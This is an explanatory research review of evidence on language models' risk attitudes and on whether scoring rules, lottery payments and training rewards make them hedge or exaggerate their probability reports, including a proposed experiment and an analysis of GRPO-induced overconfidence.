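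Personas have large effects on measured risk tolerance. Wang and colleagues gave models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance designed for people. The instruction-trained Qwen model scored 23 with a plain prompt, 45 when told to be aggressive and 16 when told to be cautious. With the plain prompt, all six models fell into the "average" category, which the paper describes as risk neutral. But "average" here means average for people, who tend to be risk averse, so the score doesn't imply neutrality.

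The language of a prompt can affect risk aversion as much as a persona does. When Song and colleagues translated the Nanjing prompt from English into Chinese, GPT-4o's coefficient rose from 0.357 to 0.951, equivalent to choosing the safer lottery two more times. The coefficient for o1-mini rose only from 0.229 to 0.250.

There is less evidence on whether the size of the stakes matters. The amounts in the Hong Kong menu were 100 times those in the Sydney menu, which should leave ρ unchanged if relative risk aversion is constant. The estimate was somewhat higher in Hong Kong for GPT-4o and somewhat lower for o1-mini. These results don't suggest that larger numbers consistently make models more cautious, but the personas also differed between the cities.

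### Does one model keep the same attitude across tasks?

A coefficient from lottery choices can help predict a model's reports only if the same attitude applies to both. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) offers some evidence that attitudes carry over between tasks. In all three of its tasks, models acted more cautiously when they judged the risk to be higher, and some were more cautious than others at the same level of perceived risk. But how strongly each model responded to risk, relative to the others, varied from task to task.

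Models' choices also depend on how they learn the odds. Ge and colleagues either stated the odds, such as a 70 percent chance of $100, or listed past payoffs from which the model could work them out. With the lists, all models moved further from maximizing expected payoff, and conversational models moved much further. Forecasting is more like working from the lists, because nobody tells the forecaster the probability.

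Models may also treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models almost always preferred a gamble with a known 50 percent chance to an urn with unknown odds, far more often than people typically do. Such caution could also pull a model's forecasts toward 0.5, even under lottery payment. But if a model considers the two chances equal, it gives up nothing by taking the known one, and its choice may be just another way of breaking a tie.

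In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined a task closer to forecasting. They gave a patient's details to four models, including two versions of GPT-5. Each model stated the probability of an illness and, separately, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then estimated which weights on a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral best explained each model's choices.

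Suppose the loss is 4 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral. If the probability of illness is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so deferring is best. At 0.6, diagnosing is best, with an expected loss of only 0.4. A model that chooses this way acts as if it had those losses. Without its stated probabilities, we couldn't tell whether a model avoided a diagnosis because it assigned a high loss to false alarms or a low probability to the illness.

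The estimated costs correctly described 61 to 82 percent of each model's decisions, while the costs the models gave when asked directly described only 24 to 60 percent. Asking a model about its attitude to risk is therefore probably not a good way to measure it.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The models' decisions usually moved toward those costs, but often too little or too much, and in a minority of cases they moved the wrong way. GPT-5's decisions moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of settings with high reasoning effort and in 25 percent with minimal effort. A scoring rule described in a prompt is also a set of stated costs, so a model may follow it just as imperfectly.

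Stating the probability in the prompt also changed the costs implied by the models' decisions. They deferred less, even when the stated probability was their own estimate. This is a problem for experiments with induced probabilities, which assume that telling the reporter the odds changes only its beliefs.

### The report that GPT-4.1's choices predict

GPT-4.1 valued a coin flip for 20 tokens the same as a sure 7.57 tokens, or 38 percent of the prize. Assuming constant absolute risk aversion, its coefficient of risk aversion times the prize is about 1. If it had that level of risk aversion and believed an event had a probability of 0.8, its best report under a quadratic scoring rule with a top payment of 20 tokens would be 0.72.

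The same calculation with the later models' certainty equivalents gives predictions of about 0.77 for GPT-5.1 and 0.78 for GPT-5.6. If 9.49 tokens corresponds to risk neutrality, these rise to about 0.79 and 0.80. Risk aversion therefore predicts almost no shading for the newer models.

The prediction of 0.72 depends on several assumptions:

- GPT-4.1 actually holds a belief of 0.8 and looks for the report with the highest expected utility.
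- It treats a described forecasting payment as it treats a described coin flip.
- Its utility function has constant absolute risk aversion. The function that Song and colleagues use can fit the same certainty equivalent, with ρ = 0.29, but predicts a report of 0.76.
- It doesn't distort probabilities. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, so their experiment can't show how it weighs a chance of 80 percent.

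The prize also has to be on the same scale as the original gamble. Buchanan and Foster's β, for example, applies to percentage returns. GPT-4o's β of 0.007 predicts a report of 0.80 if the top payment is a return of 1 percent, 0.77 if it is 20 percent, and 0.70 if it is 50 percent. We can't determine from the portfolio task which of these returns corresponds to a prize of $10.

Because the estimates are unstable, the predictions based on them are too. For a top payment of 20 percent, Llama 3.1 8B should report 0.76 according to its choices with the original wording and 0.80 according to those with the compact table.

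Loss aversion is a weaker explanation for reports of exactly 0.5. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* estimates that losses count between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as gains, depending on the model. Even with a ratio of 1.59 and the guaranteed payment as the reference point, loss aversion would lead to a report of 0.5 only for beliefs between 0.39 and 0.61.

### Preference, imitation or calculation?

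The evidence for a stable preference is that many of the models' choices are consistent. Every model that Buchanan and Foster tested chose a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and most of the models rarely made circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen risk attitude. They aimed for β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and the model's choices on new portfolios gave 0.00009 and 0.0046.

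Prompting gives much less control. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), prompting GPT-5.5 to be more risk averse changed its investment choices in sudden jumps. One might expect a model with an adjustable preference to respond more gradually.

Cautious choices could instead come from imitation. Financial writing often warns against volatile investments, and a model could repeat that advice without weighing the payoffs. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) attributes decision biases to imitation, and its design could help separate the two explanations. It told models either that most people in an experiment had rejected certain coin-toss lotteries or that most had accepted them. A model that copies people should choose as the majority reportedly did, while one with a firm preference should make the same choice in both cases. Even so, following a majority described in the prompt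 wouldn't prove that the model's usual caution came from copying people during training.

Other results don't fit the idea that models simply imitate people. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, no leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's. GPT-4o was also more cautious than the people it was role-playing in all four cities, so if it was imitating them, it exaggerated their caution. Base models' choices were harder to describe than those of instruction-trained models, though we might expect a clear pattern in base models if caution came straight from human writing.

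For the newest models, calculation may be a better explanation than either. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that these models are more stable because they more often calculate the expected values and choose the larger one. GPT-5.6 Sol did this even where one might expect legal or moral constraints to matter.

The three explanations predict different reports. A model that is consistently risk averse should shade its reports under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized rule. A model that imitates people might shade them under both. A model that calculates expected values should report its belief under either rule.

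## Do scoring rules and lottery payments change what language models report?

Adding a scoring rule to a prompt seems to have little effect on the probabilities that the strongest language models report, and nothing so far suggests that it makes them hedge. The evidence is limited because researchers have mostly measured how far reports move, not in which direction. A search of research preprints found no experiment that compares cash and lottery payments for language models. Scores have a clearer effect when developers use them as rewards in training.

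### A scoring rule in the prompt

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' reports with and without a stated scoring rule, before studying the costs implied by the models' diagnoses. They described patients to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout and asked how likely each patient was to have a condition such as structural heart disease. In a second prompt, they asked the same question after stating that the loss would be the squared difference between the estimate and the true outcome. They used four medical tasks with 200 cases each and asked every question five times.

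The table compares the effect of the notice with the ordinary variation in each model's answers. The last column shows the typical difference between two independent answers to the same prompt, calculated as √2 times the standard deviation of the model's answers to that prompt.

| Model | Standard deviation, plain prompt | Difference between prompts | Difference expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
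| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the notice changed the reports of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as repeating the same prompt did, but changed Llama's much more. In the diabetes task, Llama's answers differed by 0.25 between the two prompts, compared with a variation of 0.04 when the plain prompt was repeated.

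The differences for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are smaller than chance should produce. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5's answers differed less between the two prompts than between repeats of one prompt, which shouldn't happen if the answers are independent. The paired answers may have been correlated, or the two columns may use different averages. These figures show no sign of an effect in either model, but a shift of two or three points could easily go undetected.

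They also can't show a pull toward 0.5, because squaring the differences removes their direction. A move from 0.8 to 0.55 and a move from 0.7 to 0.95 both count as 0.25. Llama may have hedged, become bolder or answered more erratically when it read about squared error. Both prompts also ended with a sample answer that gave No and Yes a probability of 0.50 each, which might have drawn reports toward the middle with or without the notice.

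We also can't tell whether Llama responded to the incentive or just to the extra words. A rule that rewards dishonesty would help separate the two. If the loss is the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, a model that follows the incentive should claim certainty, just as it should under the rule that pays r or 1 − r. Yamin and colleagues also wrote a prompt for this rule, but they compared reports only for squared error.

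Their main test was whether a model's decisions contain information that its reports leave out. In a separate conversation, each model diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. If the report contains all the model's information about the patient, the decision shouldn't help predict who is ill among patients with the same report. It did help to some extent for every model on every task. Adding the decision to a statistical prediction of the illness reduced the squared error by 15 percent on average for Llama and by 5 or 6 percent for the others, though some of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

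This shows that the reports were incomplete, but most hedging would pass the test. If a reporter always states 0.72 when she believes 0.8, and 0.57 when she believes 0.6, her reports still distinguish the two beliefs. The test would detect a reporter who states 0.5 for a whole range of beliefs, because her decisions would reveal differences that her reports don't. It would also detect ordinary noise in the reports.

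### One report and nine decisions

To measure hedging, we need to know the right answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026) gave models tables of past cases, built so that the probability for a new case was known. In the simplest version, a table might list 50 outcomes, 41 of them positive, so the right answer is 0.82. Harder versions described each case by one, three or five yes-or-no features, and the probability depended on how many were present. The probabilities ran from 0.02 to 0.98 in steps of 0.02.

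In the prompt, Sun and colleagues gave the full quadratic formula and explained that reporting one's true probability gives the highest expected score. In separate conversations, they asked each model whether to label the new case positive under nine pairs of costs. If a false alarm costs 8 and a miss costs 2, for example, the positive label is worthwhile only when the probability is above 0.8. The nine thresholds ran from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

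They then divided each model's avoidable losses into two parts. Belief loss is the loss from acting on the reported probability instead of the true one. The optimization residual is the loss from the model's actual decisions minus the loss from the decisions its report implies. It is negative if the model decides better than its report implies. The table shows both as a share of the largest possible loss, averaged over the nine thresholds.

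| Model and reasoning setting | Belief loss, three features | Residual, three features | Belief loss, five features | Residual, five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.020 | −0.002 |
| Llama 4 Scout, thinking | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
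| Qwen 3.6 35B, none | 0.017 | 0.131 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

Sun and colleagues don't give signed errors either, but their results on the easier tasks limit how much the models could have hedged. With no features or one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had no avoidable losses at any threshold, and neither did Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. A model has no belief loss only if its report is never on the wrong side of a threshold, so these models can't have reported below 0.80 when the known probability was 0.82, or above 0.20 when it was 0.18. They could therefore have hedged by at most two points in those cases, and the same limit applies just above 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 and just below 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

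A reporter with ab = 1, as risk averse as GPT-4.1 appeared to be in its lottery choices, would state 0.74 instead of 0.82 and fail this test. But the test can't detect an ab of 0.2, about what GPT-5.6's lottery choices imply if we take them at face value, because that only lowers 0.82 to just over 0.80. So the four models hedged by a trivial amount at most in these tasks.

This is the best available evidence that a stated quadratic rule doesn't make strong models conservative. But the prompt included advice to the models that honest reporting was in their interest, so a model could follow that advice without using the formula. The score also had no monetary value. The models could find the right answer by counting, which may leave less room for hedging than forecasting an uncertain event.

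In the harder tasks, some of the apparent belief loss may come from a reasonable difference in method. The true probability depended only on the number of features present, but the prompt didn't include that fact. A model could instead estimate the probability from the share of positive outcomes among past cases with exactly the same features. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning seems to have done this, because it had almost no avoidable losses when measured against that share in either the three-feature or the five-feature task. For Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 3.6, measuring against that share didn't reduce the losses overall, so this difference in method doesn't explain their errors.

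The decisions provide a second check on the reports, because the quadratic rule is equivalent to making a decision at every threshold at once. Suppose the penalty at threshold t is t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss. A reporter who states 0.7 implies that she would give a positive label at every threshold below 0.7 and a negative one above it. If the event happens, she has missed it at every threshold from 0.7 to 1. Those penalties add up to 0.045, and doubling that gives 0.09, the squared error of her report.

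A model that holds one belief and maximizes its expected score should therefore report the probability at which its decisions switch. If it hedges only in its reports, they should fall between the switching point and 0.5. Sun and colleagues found that reports and switching points were close for GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and further apart for Llama and Qwen. The comparison can't reveal slight hedging because the thresholds were 0.1 apart. It also can't measure the models' own attitude to risk, because the decision prompt told them to choose the label with the lower expected cost.

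Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 often failed to follow that instruction. Even when Sun and colleagues removed the evidence and supplied the model's own probability, its decisions matched that probability only 88 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent with medium reasoning. Working out a risk-averse report is harder than comparing two expected costs, so deliberate hedging probably doesn't explain conservative reports from a model without extended reasoning.

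### Promised money and fictional bets

A stated payment might affect how carefully a model works as well as how it reports. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested this with 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a grid. The models were right 68.6 percent of the time when the prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1 percent when it ruled out any payment, a difference that was not statistically significant. Asking the models to act as human participants made no difference either.

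Belotti and colleagues argue that models can't respond to pay because they have no effort to adjust. That may not hold for models that can vary how long they reason before answering, although the researchers set reasoning effort to high wherever it was adjustable. The result is also weak evidence about hedging, because changing a report from 0.8 to 0.7 takes no extra work, unlike solving a Sudoku. A model could therefore ignore money when solving puzzles and still respond to it when reporting probabilities.

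Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had models predict whether other models would answer mathematics questions correctly. In one of two conditions, the models also bet up to 100,000 units of a fictional currency on each prediction at even odds and were told to finish with as much as possible. Predictions were right 81.5 percent of the time with betting and 79.1 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance in a pilot with nine runs per condition. Bet size was more informative, as predictions with bets of up to 1,000 units were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for bets of 40,000 or more.

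Todasco interprets the stakes as a signal of confidence, but they also depend on attitudes to risk. At even odds, a bettor who cares only about her average final balance should place the maximum on her surest predictions until her money runs out. Given the average balances in the pilot, the models could have placed about 850 maximum bets across the nine runs, but they placed only 170 bets of 40,000 or more. They spread their money as a risk-averse bettor would, though they may also have been copying common betting advice. Since they never stated probabilities, we can't tell whether the same caution would have moved their reports toward 0.5.

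### An experiment with cash and lottery payment

An experiment that compares the two kinds of payment directly would be cheap to run. The experimenter tells a model about an event with a known probability and asks it to report that probability under one of three descriptions of the payment. The first mentions no rule. The second describes the quadratic rule with cash, where a perfect report pays, for example, $10. The third describes the binarized rule, which turns the same score into a chance of winning $10. The experimenter then repeats the second and third with prizes of $1 and $100.

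The outcome to measure is the signed error, which is how far a report r is from the known probability p in the direction of 0.5. It is p − r when p is above 0.5 and r − p when p is below 0.5. If p is 0.8, a report of 0.72 has a signed error of +0.08, and a report of 0.88 has a signed error of −0.08.

The table shows the average reports that three kinds of reporter would give at a known probability of 0.8. The risk-averse reporter has constant absolute risk aversion, with ab = 1 when the prize is $10. The imitator's column is based on the experiments with people, which used different tasks and currencies, so its figures are rough. The last row adds a rule that rewards exaggeration.

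| Payment described in the prompt | Risk-averse reporter | Expected-score maximizer | Imitator of human subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.80 | 0.80 | About 0.80 |
| Quadratic, up to $1 | 0.79 | 0.80 | Nearly 0.80 |
| Quadratic, up to $10 | 0.72 | 0.80 | About 0.74 |
| Quadratic, up to $100 | 0.56 | 0.80 | About 0.61 |
| Binarized, any prize, chances of winning shown | 0.80 | 0.80 | About 0.71 |
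| Binarized, any prize, chances not shown | 0.80 | 0.80 | Nearly 0.80 |
| r × $10 if the event happens, (1 − r) × $10 if not | 1.00 | 1.00 | About 0.80 |

The risk-averse reporter and the imitator both move toward 0.5 as a cash prize grows, so cash alone would not distinguish them. The binarized rule distinguishes them if the prompt lists the chance of winning for each report. The imitator should then shade its reports toward 0.5, as many people do, while the risk-averse reporter should return to 0.80.

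The last row, like Healy and Kagel's test with people, checks whether the payment affects the report at all. A model that still reports 0.80 when exaggeration pays may be ignoring the rule, or it may understand the rule but refuse to misstate a probability for money. To tell which, the experimenter should ask the model afterward which report would have earned the most on average.

Two other kinds of reporter could complicate the interpretation. The first is a model that doesn't combine its chances into an overall chance of winning, so it may hedge under the binarized rule just as an imitator would. Adding the overall chance for each report to the prompt should reduce that model's hedging but might not affect an imitator's. The second is a model with constant relative risk aversion. Changing the prize wouldn't reveal this risk aversion, but comparing the quadratic and binarized rules would.

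Several details of the prompts could decide the result:

- Half of the prompts should include the advice that honesty gives the highest expected score, and half should leave it out. Sun and colleagues' prompt always contained it, so their results can't show how models respond to the formula alone.
- Any sample answer should use a random number rather than 0.50.
- The question should ask about the event in half of the prompts and about its opposite in the other half, so that a general lean toward Yes cancels out.
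- Some prompts should state the probability, and others should give evidence from which the model can calculate it. A model may just copy a stated number.
- The names "quadratic" and "binarized" should not appear. A model that has read about these rules may recall the recommended answer without considering the payoffs.

An experimenter could adapt the wording for the lottery from instructions used in experiments with people. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants earned a score of up to 17 and won £3 if it was at least as high as a random whole number from 1 to 17. The instructions included worked examples, such as a score of 8 giving a 47 percent chance of winning. The experimenter could replace this score with 100 times the quadratic score and draw a number from 1 to 100.

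The number of answers needed depends on how much they vary. If the standard deviation is 0.1, as in the medical tasks, 25 answers per condition would usually be enough to detect a pull of 0.08, the amount predicted at ab = 1. Detecting a pull of 0.02, closer to what the newest models' lottery choices imply, would take about 400 per condition. These numbers are for testing one model, and the experimenter would need to test many models to draw conclusions about models in general.

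### When the score trains the model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a program gives the answer a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward can be the score that a scoring rule gives to the model's reported probability. Unlike a stated payment, this score changes how the model will answer in the future, even if the model is never told the rule and has no preference for high scores.

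The simplest training algorithms are designed to maximize average reward, as a risk-neutral reporter would, so a proper scoring rule favors honest reports whatever attitude to risk the model shows when it chooses between lotteries. Binarizing the reward doesn't change this. A binarized reward is 1 with probability equal to the quadratic score and 0 otherwise, so each report earns the same average reward as it would under the quadratic score. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) uses this conversion to pay people for reporting a mean.

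The binarized reward is much noisier, though. With p and r both at 0.8, the quadratic reward is 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Its average is 0.84 and its variance is

0.8 × 0.12² + 0.2 × 0.48² = 0.058.

The extra random draw in the binarized reward makes learning slower. The binarized reward is 1 with probability 0.84, so its variance is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134. Reports of 0.8 and 0.7 differ by only 0.01 in average reward. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 3,300 independent trials per report with the quadratic reward and 11,000 with the binarized one. An algorithm that maximizes average reward gains nothing from the lottery, because it has no risk aversion to remove.

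### When training is not risk neutral

The two rewards stop being equivalent if the algorithm maximizes something other than the average reward. Suppose a developer wants to avoid very low rewards and has the algorithm maximize the average of −e^(−reward), which gives the training objective constant absolute risk aversion. With the quadratic reward, the best report for an event with probability 0.8 falls to 0.72, as it does for a person with ab = 1. With the binarized reward, it stays at 0.80, so lottery payment has the same advantage in training as it has, in theory, for people.

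A more common change pushes reports in the other direction, toward overconfidence. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) traces the overconfidence to this division.

To see why, take a group of reports close to 0.8 on an event with that probability. All of them face the same outcome. If the event happens, raising a report by a small amount increases its quadratic reward by 0.4 times that amount. If it doesn't happen, the reward falls by 1.6 times that amount. Without the division, the average push is

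0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0,

so the reports stay where they are. But the rewards within the group are also four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two pushes equally strong, and the average becomes proportional to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The algorithm raises the reports and keeps raising them toward 1. In effect, the division has turned a proper rule into the rule that pays r or 1 − r. The same thing happens with the logarithmic rule, because dividing by the spread removes the difference in steepness that made the rule proper.

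Binarizing the reward doesn't solve this problem. It keeps the average reward for every report the same, but under this algorithm it changes where the reports settle. If every answer in a large group gets its own random draw, most of the spread in rewards comes from the draws. Repeating the calculation with that spread shows the reports settling at about 0.97 when the probability is 0.8.

*AlphaBet* (2026) tested the effect of the division by training a forecasting model, GLM-4.5-Air, with the quadratic and logarithmic rules, each with and without the division. With either reward, the division gradually worsened the forecasts on both scoring rules, but the model stayed about as good at picking the most likely outcome. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the reports became too extreme. This agrees with the theory and means that a forecaster trained on a proper score can still be badly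 overconfident.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

When a model reports confidence in its own answer, it also chooses the event it is forecasting, since it can give a different answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) analyzes a reward that adds a quadratic penalty for the stated confidence, q, to a bonus of 1 for a correct answer. The model earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. If it states its true chance of being right, p, its average reward is

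p[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p² = p².

An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.36 on average, and one with an 80 percent chance earns 0.64. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it can encourage wrong answers. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward for reporting p honestly is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is zero for an answer that is certainly wrong, about −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right, and positive only when p is above roughly 65 percent. On a hard question, the model could therefore get a higher average reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

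The bonus for a correct answer is also a stake in the event. It doesn't affect the best confidence report when the algorithm maximizes average reward, but under the risk-averse objective above, a model with an 80 percent chance of being right should state 0.56 instead of 0.80. If the developer binarized the quadratic part, the best report would rise only to about 0.60, because lottery payment doesn't remove the motive to hedge against an outside stake.

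*ConfTuner* (2025) trains stated confidence more directly. Before a model writes a confidence number, it assigns a probability to each number it could write. The method applies a version of the quadratic rule to all these probabilities at once, instead of scoring one sampled number at a time. The paper proves that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance of being right.

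### Better reports without better decisions

Sun and colleagues also tested whether training models on their probability reports improved their decisions. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on three tasks: the tables with five features, hail forecasts based on weather conditions, and estimates of respiratory infection from clinical notes. One version, belief-only training, rewarded a report r with 1 − (r − p)², where p was the true probability. Another, decision-only training, rewarded good decisions and did not score the reports.

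The belief-only reward uses the true probability, p, instead of the outcome, so luck doesn't affect it. It favors the same report as the quadratic scoring rule, since their averages differ only by p(1 − p), which doesn't depend on the report. It also avoids the overconfidence that dividing by the standard deviation can cause, because it is always highest when the report equals p. Developers can use it only where they know the true probabilities, which rules out most real forecasts.

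The table shows how each kind of training changed Qwen's errors and losses. Negative numbers are improvements. In the last column, the model made its decision in the same conversation, right after its report.

| Task and training | Squared error of reports | Belief loss | Total loss, separate conversations | Total loss, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, belief-only | −0.072 | −0.045 | −0.031 | −0.046 |
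| Tables, decision-only | −0.015 | −0.013 | −0.015 | −0.010 |
| Weather, belief-only | −0.130 | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Weather, decision-only | −0.024 | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Clinical notes, belief-only | −0.089 | −0.079 | −0.025 | −0.037 |
| Clinical notes, decision-only | −0.040 | −0.035 | −0.180 | −0.073 |

Belief-only training made the reports much more accurate on every task. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the size of the drop means that the typical error before training was at least 0.27 on the tables and 0.36 on the weather task. At ab = 1, a risk-averse reporter would shade a belief of 0.8 by only 0.08, and the prompts for these reports didn't mention a scoring rule or payment. Most of the original error must therefore have come from poor estimates, which the training corrected, rather than from hedging.

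The improvement didn't always carry over to decisions. On the weather task, belief-only training reduced the total loss by 0.111 when the model could see its own report, but by only 0.024 when it decided in a separate conversation. Decision-only training greatly improved decisions made in a separate conversation but left the reports almost as inaccurate as before. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut from the evidence to the decision without forming a probability that it could report. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on its reports for the weather task, the reports improved but its decisions got worse, even when it could see its report.

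When a scoring rule improves a model's reports, it is hard to say what the rule has changed. If a person stops hedging, her reports move closer to beliefs that were already guiding her decisions. But belief-only training improved Qwen's reports on the weather task without giving the model a single belief that guided both its reports and its decisions. After the training, its reports agreed with its separate decisions less often than before.
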